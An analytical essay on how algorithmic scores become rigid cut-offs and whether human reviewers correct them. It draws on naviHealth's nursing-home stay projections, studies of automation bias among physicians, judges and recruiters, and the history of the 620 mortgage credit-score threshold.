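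An estimated length of stay is a poor way to decide when to stop paying. If the estimate is close to the median for similar patients, about half of them will have stayed longer. A payer that treats it as a deadline will cut such patients off early, even if the estimate is flawless. The biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman that the neediest patients would be the ones to suffer.

The estimate is also the wrong measure for deciding coverage, because it is based on how long earlier patients stayed, not how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that people leave nursing homes for many reasons besides recovery, including a lack of money or poor insurance. A tool trained on their departures will project shorter stays for people like them. This hardly matters for planning, where the aim is to predict when the patient will leave.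 But an insurer that uses the estimate as a standard for coverage will stop paying for some patients sooner because earlier patients could not afford to stay.

Frances Walter's case shows how a planning estimate can become a cut-off. She was 85 and had a shattered shoulder, and an algorithm estimated she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, which used naviHealth to manage such stays, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, according to records reporters obtained.

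More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. The ruling concerns one patient in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth and before the targets in the internal documents. But it is a court finding, not an allegation. The medical director's note is also hard to reconcile with naviHealth's statement that it does not use the tool to determine coverage.

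### New staff and a new normal

Most informal understandings about a tool are unwritten and known only to the people who use it. An experienced therapist may know that the projected date is usually too early for stroke patients, or that her old manager never minded a few extra days. When she leaves, her replacement learns the job from the training material.

naviHealth's clinical staff grew considerably after the 2020 acquisition, and the new owner standardised their training and their answers to common questions. Former staff told Ross and Herman that the standards often favoured the cheapest type of care and the projected discharge date. One training document gave coordinators a reply to use when a nurse objected that a patient was not safe to leave. They were to say, in part, that the projection came from a nationwide comparison with people whose conditions were about as severe, and to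 ask the nurse why this patient should be an exception.

The company said it meant such prompts to draw out evidence from nursing homes, and asking for evidence is reasonable. But the question also shifts the burden of proof to the nurse. If the projection were advice, the coordinator would need a reason to follow it. Instead, it stands unless the nurse can think of a persuasive reason to depart from it while on the telephone.

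One former medical reviewer said that following the algorithms at the expense of clinical judgment "was very different from before we were owned by Optum", the UnitedHealth division that bought the company. Someone who joined in 2022 would not have seen the earlier practice, and would probably have assumed that following the projected date was the normal way to do the job.

This mechanism is the least well documented. The reporting describes a company that grew and changed hands, but nobody appears to have measured what happened as individual employees left. UnitedHealth told the court that identifying every medical director and coordinator involved would mean naming thousands of current and former employees. It now has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, so there has probably been a lot of turnover.

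### The case for fixed rules

Deployers have good reasons to prefer a rule to a person's judgment. Two recruiters can reach opposite conclusions about the same application, and one recruiter may judge it differently in the morning and in the evening. A rule treats identical scores the same way. It is also fast, which helps applicants who would otherwise wait weeks for an answer. Employers told the ICO that automation had significant benefits, and members of the public who answered an ICO survey accepted that it can make choices fairer and more consistent. They were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, but warier of profiling tools such as online behavioural assessments.

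Rules also protect people from arbitrary discretion. A coordinator who can extend any stay at will might do so for a patient whose daughter is a lawyer but not for one with no visitors. Brian Moore, a physician who contests denials for patients in North Carolina, complained to Ross and Herman about variation in medical decisions and misapplication of Medicare's criteria. Part of his complaint is about too much discretion, which a good rule would help with.

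The professionals on the other side also have interests of their own. The same reporters note that for decades nursing homes made healthy profits by keeping patients as long as they could, and sometimes billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or never delivered. UnitedHealth Group argues that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to contain such costs. One former coordinator supported the algorithm because it aimed to get people home sooner, where most want to be and where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several others found it helpful and objected only to how the company applied it.

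These are good arguments for having rules, but they don't justify every rule. Medicare itself has some strict ones. The coordinators' training document included an instruction to remind nursing homes that a feeding tube counts as skilled care only if it supplies at least 26% of a patient's daily calories. That cutoff is as rigid as any algorithm, and a patient at 25% may feel unfairly treated. But it concerns the patient's own condition, and a family can look it up in Medicare's coverage rules and check it against the medical chart. The 1% target was in confidential documents and depended on how long other people had stayed, so a family had no way to show that their mother met it.

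A US judge drew a similar line in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), ruling that nursing home patients are entitled to an individual assessment of their need for physical therapy. The judge also ruled that the government cannot let its intermediaries deny claims under "blanket rules" that no law or regulation supports. The ruling leaves room for fixed rules that have legal authority.

The ICO gives British employers a comparable choice. They can reject low scorers automatically if they apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions, or they can have a person properly consider every candidate. An employer with 2,000 applicants and one recruiter will probably have to take the first option, and must then tell applicants about the automation and let them ask for a human review.

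## Do people who keep the final say correct the model?

A human review helps a rejected applicant only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. For more than thirty years, researchers have tested whether people notice, usually by giving them some faulty advice and counting how often they follow it. Even experts follow much of it. Studies of professionals at work are more encouraging, but they are fewer and mostly cover people who could form their own view of each case.

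### The early experiments

Some of the first evidence came from aviation. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) put pilots through a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

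Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Its users missed events it failed to announce (errors of omission) and followed its recommendations when other, fully reliable instruments showed that these were wrong (errors of commission). People without the computer did better at monitoring.

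Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. They found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%.

The recent experiments mostly test errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission may matter more for triage, where the typical mistake is failing to open a file that the software never flagged.

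### Doctors with faulty advice

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

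Participants did not have to look at the recommendations, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, participants lost an average of about 28 points on those cases.

The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Other studies compare people working with and without AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided level. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images of dark and light cells. On the images where the simulated AI was wrong, people with its advice made errors about a third of the time, compared with 4% for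 people who worked alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

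Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

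When a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, the physician kept the right answer about 65% of the time. Physicians who thought that none of CORA's cited sources supported its wrong answer kept 23 of 25 right answers, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted an answer may have been readier to find its sources unconvincing. Still, a citation probably makes a wrong answer look as if someone has checked it.

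A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found much less deference. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with AI support. In 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of those changes, 38 were from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right, so on this measure the advice introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

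### Biased advice in hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, ran a similar experiment on hiring. They recruited 528 people online who were not professional recruiters, although many had some hiring experience. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four, two White and two from another racial group, were about equally qualified.

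Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. For well-paid jobs, when the simulated AI recommended only White or only non-White candidates, participants chose a majority from the recommended group about 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no significant difference. Even participants who called the recommendations poor often followed them.

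The four candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't make participants' choices any worse. The experiment shows how easily bias can pass through a reviewer when the files don't clearly favor one candidate, as is often the case with applicants close to a cut-off, but it doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on a machine's advice.

### Professionals who did not simply defer

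The best-known case of people correcting a model comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a risk score, but a technical fault sometimes caused it to show the wrong one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

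The workers probably managed this because they had information the tool lacked. The score came from county records, but the workers had also heard callers describe what was happening to the child. In the terms of the earlier test, they had the epistemic access to disagree. A later study by Cheng and colleagues found that the workers also reduced the difference between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, from the 20% that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9%.

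*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises both Allegheny studies and reports a much larger experiment at a selective US university. The researchers built two models that were about equally accurate but gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one model, chosen at random. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

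This is strong evidence that the officers did not treat the score as final. But every officer saw some score, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. The university also didn't apply a score threshold at any stage. An officer who reads each applicant's essays and recommendation letters is like the supermarket's recruiter in the first year rather than the second.

Judges also seem to change their decisions little when given algorithmic advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first real-world randomised trial of pretrial risk scores. In randomly selected cases, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant received scores and a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known risk tool. The paper reports that this had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

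A judge who ignores all of a tool's advice is not correcting it, because the judge also ignores the good advice. Ignoring it may have been sensible here, though. *Man and machine* (2026) reports a later comparison in which the tool's bail recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own and were unnecessarily harsh.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world randomised trial in hospitals, in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. The researchers could barely tell these doctors' clinical notes from those of colleagues who had no chatbot, and took this as evidence that doctors were not copying its assessments. This is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot's assessments usually matched what the doctors would have written anyway.

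### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

A reviewer can disagree with the software often and still correct few of its errors. In *selective adherence*, people follow advice that matches their prior views and override advice that doesn't.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested how people in the Netherlands respond to advice from algorithms and human experts. In an experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whichever source it came from. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest this was because the civil servants had just lived through a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part. Neither experiment found that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert.

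Selective adherence also seems to occur outside the laboratory. Kentucky introduced a default bail recommendation based on risk scores. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the study, Albright found that judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. These overrides therefore widened racial disparities in detention.

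The hiring experiment does not fit this pattern well, because participants followed the AI whether or not its bias matched common stereotypes about race and status. They may have had no strong views of their own. They were also study participants, whereas a judge has years of habits and opinions.

Some selective overriding is legitimate. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. A judge may well think that a young person deserves a lighter sentence even if the prediction is accurate. An override rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were justified. In Allegheny County, people tended to override scores that were wrong, while in Kentucky overrides depended partly on the defendant's race.

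### What makes people more or less likely to catch an error

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an output when it is harder to verify independently. A hotline worker can check a score against what the caller has just said.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops did not record how many errors they caught.

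The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts more likely to follow bad advice, and the rate of these harmful changes stayed at about 7%. But it seemed to make their final estimates less accurate.

Rare errors do little damage overall, but they may also be harder to catch. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Pathologists went wrong by adopting the model's error in 12, or 0.2% of the total. If a model is wrong once in 200 files, a reviewer who reads 40 a day sees about one error a week, and the rest of the files reinforce the impression that the model is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's early experience with a system strongly shapes their later behaviour,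 which is why the radiologists' ten correct suggestions matter.

In a second study, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. So it matters what people are held accountable for. The naviHealth coordinators were also accountable for their work, but their target measured how closely stays matched the algorithm's projections.

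The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. Expertise also helped the radiologists, but the most experienced still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

A reviewer who records a view before seeing the advice has something to compare it with. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and 41% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Overall, they did not perform significantly better or worse than people who saw the advice from the start. Judging first seems to make people more independent,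 which helps only when they are right. The dermatology physicians also judged first, and still gave up about a third of the right answers that CORA contradicted with a wrong one.

Changes to the display can help. In a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, accuracy cues raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

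### When two are worse than one

Even a reviewer who catches errors may not improve the results. Suppose a model is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, but also replaces a share w of its right answers with wrong ones. The reviewer improves accuracy only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w.

If the model is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects half of its errors, the reviewer fixes 1% of all cases. Overall accuracy still falls if the reviewer also changes more than about 1% of the model's right answers to wrong ones. As the model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

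In the dermatology study, the counts that Chanda and colleagues report imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians who had its help were right in 82.6%. They were right in 31 decisions that CORA got wrong, but wrong in 67 that it got right. In 61 of those 67, the physician started with a wrong answer and did not switch to CORA's right one. Too little trust therefore caused more errors than too much, and the physicians would still have trailed CORA even if they had resisted all of its bad advice.

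The same thing happens across many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35).

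The results behind these averages vary widely between studies. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. But the same team reached a similar conclusion in 2024 using conventional methods and an almost entirely different set of studies, most of them about older kinds of AI. That analysis covered 106 experiments and found that the pair scored 0.23 lower than the better partner.

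The 2024 result depended on which partner was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that pairs did better than the human alone when the human was stronger (g = 0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). This is probably because someone who is good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad, while a weaker partner often can't. As models improve, reviewers will more often be the weaker partner.

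Combining people and AI sometimes improves results. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model did about 10% better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies where people and AI divided the work, although other features of those studies could explain this. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams checked social science research. Human teams that used AI did no better than those that didn't, and teams led by AI did worse.

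A deployer that adds a reviewer should therefore compare the accuracy of the software alone, the person alone and the two together on the same cases. Even if the software alone is the most accurate, the reviewer may be worth keeping, because the errors they catch may be much worse than the ones they introduce. The cost rule accounts for that difference, which an average accuracy score misses. Some decisions, such as college admissions, also have no agreed right answer to measure accuracy against. But a reviewer costs money and can make the results worse by adding errors of their own.

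### From the laboratory to hundreds of cases a day

Laboratory studies may exaggerate deference to AI, because a participant who follows bad advice harms nobody. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found steep drops in face-matching performance when the AI was wrong, and suggests that participants may agree more readily because they have little reason to scrutinise its answers. A hotline worker has a strong reason to scrutinise them, because dismissing a report could leave a child in danger.

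Participants also get little chance to learn when the software is likely to be wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better in studies that gave feedback, especially if the AI also explained its answers. This finding is tentative because only ten papers included feedback.

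Workers can learn things over months that a study participant can't learn in an hour, but only if they find out how their cases turned out. A recruiter who accepts the software's rejections never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Years of working this way could make her faster and more confident without making her any better at spotting the software's mistakes.

In other respects, the experiments made it easier to correct the model than the workplace does. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and the hiring participants had nearly a minute for each qualified candidate. The advice was also wrong often, in half of the cases for the group in Pakistan that received faulty advice and in 30% of the later mammograms, so an alert participant had several chances to become suspicious. A product that was wrong this often would probably not stay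 in use for long.

The field studies that found independent judgment also provide little evidence about reviewers who clear hundreds of cases a day from a dashboard, and none followed such a reviewer for months. They studied hotline workers, admissions officers and judges, who had professional training and could draw on information beyond the score. The findings probably apply to other reviewers in that position.

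Suppose that person reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds, and the model is wrong in 2% of them, so there are eight errors to find. A reviewer who resisted wrong advice as often as the dermatology physicians did would miss about three, and one who did as badly as the inexperienced radiologists would miss about six. Over 220 working days, the reviewer would approve roughly 600 to 1,400 wrong decisions. The number could be higher, because those physicians and radiologists were not reviewing 400 cases a day.

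## How did a credit-score guideline become a lending cut-off?

US mortgage lenders have used a credit score of 620 as a threshold for about thirty years. In the mid-1990s, the two largest buyers of American mortgages told lenders to take particular care with applications that scored below 620. By 1997 many lenders were refusing these applications, although both buyers still accepted such loans. The score became an official minimum only in 2009, and in November 2025 one of the buyers, Fannie Mae, removed that minimum from its software.

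Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are companies that the US government chartered to support home lending. They buy mortgages from banks and mortgage companies, which can then lend the money again, but do not lend to home buyers themselves. They turn most of the loans into securities for investors. The credit score in the guideline is the FICO score, named after Fair, Isaac and Company. It summarizes a person's credit record, but not their income or savings, as a number usually between 500 and 800. A higher number means a lower risk of missed payments.

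Fair Isaac was the score's developer, and the lenders were its deployers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supplied the instructions for using it, and they had unusual power over the lenders because they were also the lenders' biggest customers.

### Three levels of review

In 1995, Freddie Mac wrote to lenders setting out three levels of review based on the borrower's credit score. Bubb and Kaufman quote the letter in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. Above 660, the lender needed only a basic review to confirm that the borrower was willing to repay. Between 620 and 660, it was to review the whole credit history. Below 620, it was to be cautious and review that history in particular detail.

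The thresholds determined how closely lenders should review an application, not whether they should refuse it. But Freddie Mac added that, without extenuating circumstances, lenders should view a score below 620 as a strong indication that the borrower was not willing enough to repay. A loan officer in a hurry could easily read that as an instruction to refuse the loan.

The companies had good reason to worry about low scores. According to American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring*, loans below 620 typically made up about 1% of a portfolio, while Fannie Mae attributed about half of all defaults to loans with particularly low scores. Suppose a lender has 10,000 loans and 100 of them default. On these figures, the 100 borrowers below 620 account for 50 of the defaults. Approving their applications unread would be reckless, but the other 50 borrowers repay, so it is worth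 reviewing each application to judge whether the borrower is likely to repay.

In its 1997 guidance, Fannie Mae used similar tiers and stated that it did not specify a minimum score. An underwriter, the person who assesses the application, could approve a borrower with a score below 620 if other strengths made up for it.

That July, the Los Angeles Times' *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier* reported that many lenders had apparently taken the tiers as "cast in stone" and would not proceed with loans to applicants who scored below 620. Freddie Mac had just sent lenders a memo to correct this. David Andrukonis, a senior vice president, wrote that some lenders might be treating 620 as a "line of acceptability". He said a score of 610 might be weak but acceptable, and the memo gave the example of a borrower with a score of 585 who had 30% equity in the home. An applicant with a score of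 630 could still be a bad risk.

Lenders were probably stricter than the guidance because they might have to buy back any loan they sold that broke the rules. In 1995 Fannie Mae's chairman promised not to second-guess past loans on the basis of the new scores, but American Banker noted that the promise was temporary and that Freddie Mac was already using scores in its quality control. A lender that refused a good applicant with a score of 610 lost the income from one loan, but a lender that approved a bad one might have to explain to its biggest customer why it had ignored the score.

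As Bubb and Kaufman point out, lenders that sold to the two companies also had a contractual duty to follow the guidance, and risked a lawsuit or the end of the relationship if they didn't. A lender could approve a borrower with a score of 610, but only after a detailed review. The 620 cut-off therefore began as a binding rule about how carefully to check applications, which many lenders turned into a rule about whom to refuse.

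### The rule in the software

From the mid-1990s, most lenders assessed applications with one of two programs, Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector. These used the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the borrower's debts relative to income, and other details. They recommended either "approve" (or "accept") or "refer" (or "caution"), and neither program had a "reject" recommendation.

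The lender usually granted the loan without further work after an "approve", but could begin a manual review after a "refer". In that review, an underwriter would ask about unusual income, savings or the reasons for missed payments, perhaps interview the applicant, and then judge the application as a whole.

Both programs calculated risk on a smooth scale, so a score of 619 produced almost the same estimate as 620. But they also applied override rules to certain categories of borrower, including those below 620, so an applicant with 619 was much more likely to get a "refer" than a similar applicant with 620. The threshold spread well beyond the contracts that had required it, because lenders also used the programs for loans they never meant to sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, including "jumbo" loans, which were too large for either company to buy.

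Formally, the software automated only approvals, much as ETIAS does for travellers. Whether a referral for manual review became a refusal depended on the lender. Because a manual review takes hours, a lender with plenty of easy applications could leave the difficult ones unreviewed. If it always did so, the software's output determined the outcome, which is close to the situation the EU's highest court considered in its SCHUFA ruling on German credit scores.

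### What changes between 619 and 620

Bubb and Kaufman examined 12.9 million loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to buy. Lenders made about 36% more loans at 620 than the trend just below it would predict. Among jumbo loans the gap was wider, with 1,530 loans at a score of 619 and 3,238 at 620. People with 619 and 620 are practically the same, so the jump must come mainly from how lenders treated them. (A developer can look for similar jumps to detect whether deployers are applying its score as a cut-off.)

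The default rate also jumped at 620. Just below that score, 23.2% of borrowers fell at least 61 days behind within three years. At 620 the rate was 3.3 percentage points higher, even though these borrowers had slightly better scores.

The lower default rate just below 620 suggests that lenders read those applicants' files and screened out some of the riskier ones. If lenders had refused some applicants without reading their files, they would have made fewer loans, but the remaining borrowers would have defaulted about as often as those just above 620. Lenders may also have insisted on safer terms, since Bubb and Kaufman found that features such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value also changed at 620.

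The figures also give a rough idea of whom the lenders turned away. For every 100 loans just below 620, there were about 136 just above it. About 23 of the 100 below the line defaulted, compared with about 36 of the 136 above it, so the 36 additional loans account for about 13 defaults, a rate of 36%. If the two groups differed only because lenders rejected 36 more applicants below the line, the reviews did screen out riskier borrowers, but about 23 of those 36 would have kept up with their payments.

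In those years, lenders made roughly a quarter fewer ordinary-sized loans just below a score of 620 than just above it, but they still made thousands of loans to people with lower scores, so 620 was not an absolute bar.

### Did the lenders or the investors draw the line?

Economists have disagreed about why lenders treated the two groups differently. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, blamed the investors who bought the loans. They studied more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all sold to private investors. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, more than twice as many had credit scores just above 620 as just below it. Those just above 620 also defaulted about 20% more often, a difference of roughly one percentage point on an average default rate of 5%.

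According to Keys and colleagues, investors had adopted a credit score of 620 as a rule of thumb and bought loans above it more readily. A lender that expects to sell a loan soon has little reason to check the borrower carefully, because someone else will bear any loss. It checks a borrower with a score of 619 more carefully because it may have to keep that loan.

If this is right, lenders should have sold a larger *share* of their loans just above 620. The main dataset that Keys and colleagues used contained only loans that had been sold, so they could count those loans but not calculate what share of all loans they made up. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at 619 and sells 93, and makes 136 loans at 620 and sells 126. It sells 33 more loans at 620, but its chance of keeping any given loan is about 7% at both scores, so it has no more reason to be careless at 620 than at 619.

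This is roughly what Bubb and Kaufman found when they included unsold loans. Lenders sold about 93.5% of ordinary-sized loans just below 620, and the share fell by 0.6 points at 620. They also applied the rival method to unsold loans alone. The number of these loans also jumped at 620 and their default rate rose by 6.5 points, which by the same reasoning would prove that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

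Keys and colleagues replied that there were two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and one supplying private investors, and that combining them hid the jump in the private one. Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, answered that 18% of the loans in their sample had passed between the two kinds of owner, so the markets overlapped. The private market also collapsed in 2008, yet the jump in lending at 620 kept growing until at least 2010. Finally, in Keys and colleagues' own data from one lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 points at 620 while the default rate rose by 10. Such a small change in the chance of selling a loan seems unlikely to have had such a large effect.

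Bubb and Kaufman's argument seems stronger, although investors may have reinforced the threshold in some cases. The share of jumbo loans sold rose by two percentage points at a score of 620. Bubb and Kaufman say their results do not settle whether selling loans made lending more careless in general.

Both sides trace 620 to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, much of the jump at 620 shows the guideline working as its issuers intended, because lenders examined applicants below that score more closely and found more reasons to reject them. The lenders that Freddie Mac corrected in 1997 were using the guideline differently.

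### When a cut-off makes sense

Even a careful lender may want a sharp credit-score cut-off. An underwriter either interviews an applicant or doesn't, and the interview costs about the same whatever the applicant's score. Bubb and Kaufman built a simple model around this fixed cost.

Let x be the share of applicants with a given score who would repay. The lender lends 1 unit and gets back R if the borrower repays and nothing otherwise. It can pay c to investigate an applicant. If the applicant would default, the investigation reveals this with probability s. The lender has three options.

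| Option | Expected profit |
|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 |
| Lend without investigating | Rx − 1 |
| Investigate, and lend unless this exposes a defaulter | Rx − 1 + (1 − x)s − c |

Investigating is better than lending unchecked when (1 − x)s is greater than c, or when x is below the *screening threshold*, 1 − c/s. Investigating is better than refusing when x is above the *lending threshold*, (1 − s + c)/(R − s). A lender that follows both thresholds investigates only the applicants between them, refusing those below the lending threshold and approving those above the screening threshold.

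Suppose a $100,000 loan returns $120,000 if repaid, and a $1,000 investigation catches half of all defaulters. The screening threshold is then a 98% chance of repayment, and the lending threshold is about 73%. An investigation saves $1,500 on average when the chance of repayment is 97%, which is more than it costs, but only $500 when the chance is 99%. Just below 98%, investigations catch half of the defaulters, so about 1% of loans go bad. Just above 98%, lenders don't investigate, and about 2% go bad. The model therefore produces the same odd jump in defaults as the real data without assuming that anyone is careless.

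Refusing everyone below a fixed cut-off without reading their applications is sometimes reasonable. In the example, if an applicant's chance of repaying is below 73%, even an investigated loan loses money on average. But Bubb and Kaufman identify 620 with the screening threshold, so a lender that refuses everyone below 620 is rejecting applicants it should investigate. In the example, an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying is worth $12,000 to a lender that investigates and $8,000 to one that lends unchecked. A lender that refuses everyone below 98% earns nothing from this applicant.

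The lender should also stop investigating and use a single cut-off if an investigation would cost more than about $8,300. That cut-off would be 83%, the point at which an unchecked loan breaks even, rather than 98%. The benefits office had the same problem when it dropped its reviewer but kept the threshold for review.

The model counts only the lender's profit and leaves out any harm to applicants who are refused. It also assumes the score is all the lender knows before investigating. Bubb and Kaufman acknowledge that the best cut-off would vary with the rest of the application, and describe 620 as an imperfect but useful rule of thumb.

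### From guideline to official minimum

Fannie Mae had previously said it had no minimum credit score, but it introduced one during the financial crisis. Mortgage News Daily's *Fannie Mae Tightens Loan Criteria for Credit Scores* reports that the minimum was set at 580 for most loans in 2008. Many lenders already required 600, according to the industry newsletter Chrisman Commentary (2008). Fannie Mae raised its minimum to 620 in late 2009. National Mortgage News reported that it did so because borrowers below 620 were generally nine times more likely than others to fall seriously behind. Fannie Mae still allowed exceptions for some loans that a person had reviewed.

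Lenders also set minimum scores well above the official ones for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency whose insurance lets lenders recover most of their money if a borrower defaults. *The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2016) describes how several large lenders began to require a score of at least 620 for FHA loans in early 2009, when the agency had no minimum. In 2010 the agency introduced a minimum of 500, or 580 for borrowers with small down payments. Two of the largest lenders responded to that year's rules by raising their own minimum to 640 for loans they bought from other lenders.

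Lenders worried mainly about being expelled from the programme, not about the insured loans themselves. The government had announced that it would expel lenders if too many of their loans defaulted. This made each default more harmful to the lender without changing the applicant's chance of repaying, and in Bubb and Kaufman's model, lenders raise their threshold when defaults harm them more. The agency would insure a borrower with a score of 610, but its enforcement policy gave lenders a reason to refuse that borrower. Laufer and Paciorek estimate that minimum scores reduced the total number of new mortgages by about 2% in the years after the crisis, with much larger effects on people near the thresholds.

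Mandatory human review can also keep people from getting loans. Until August 2016, the FHA required an underwriter to review every borrower who had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. It then let software approve these loans directly. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* that the number of loans to low-score borrowers rose by about 10%, with no detectable increase in missed payments. The increase was about 10% for White borrowers but only 1% for Black borrowers.

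A shortage of underwriters does not seem to explain this, because lending grew more where lenders were less busy. Fear of the regulator may be part of the reason. Gao and colleagues expected banks to worry more about official scrutiny than other lenders do, and banks increased their lending more. An underwriter has to defend approving a risky loan, but an approval from the agency's own software needs less defending. The review requirement had limited lending to these borrowers, and automating approvals eased that limit.

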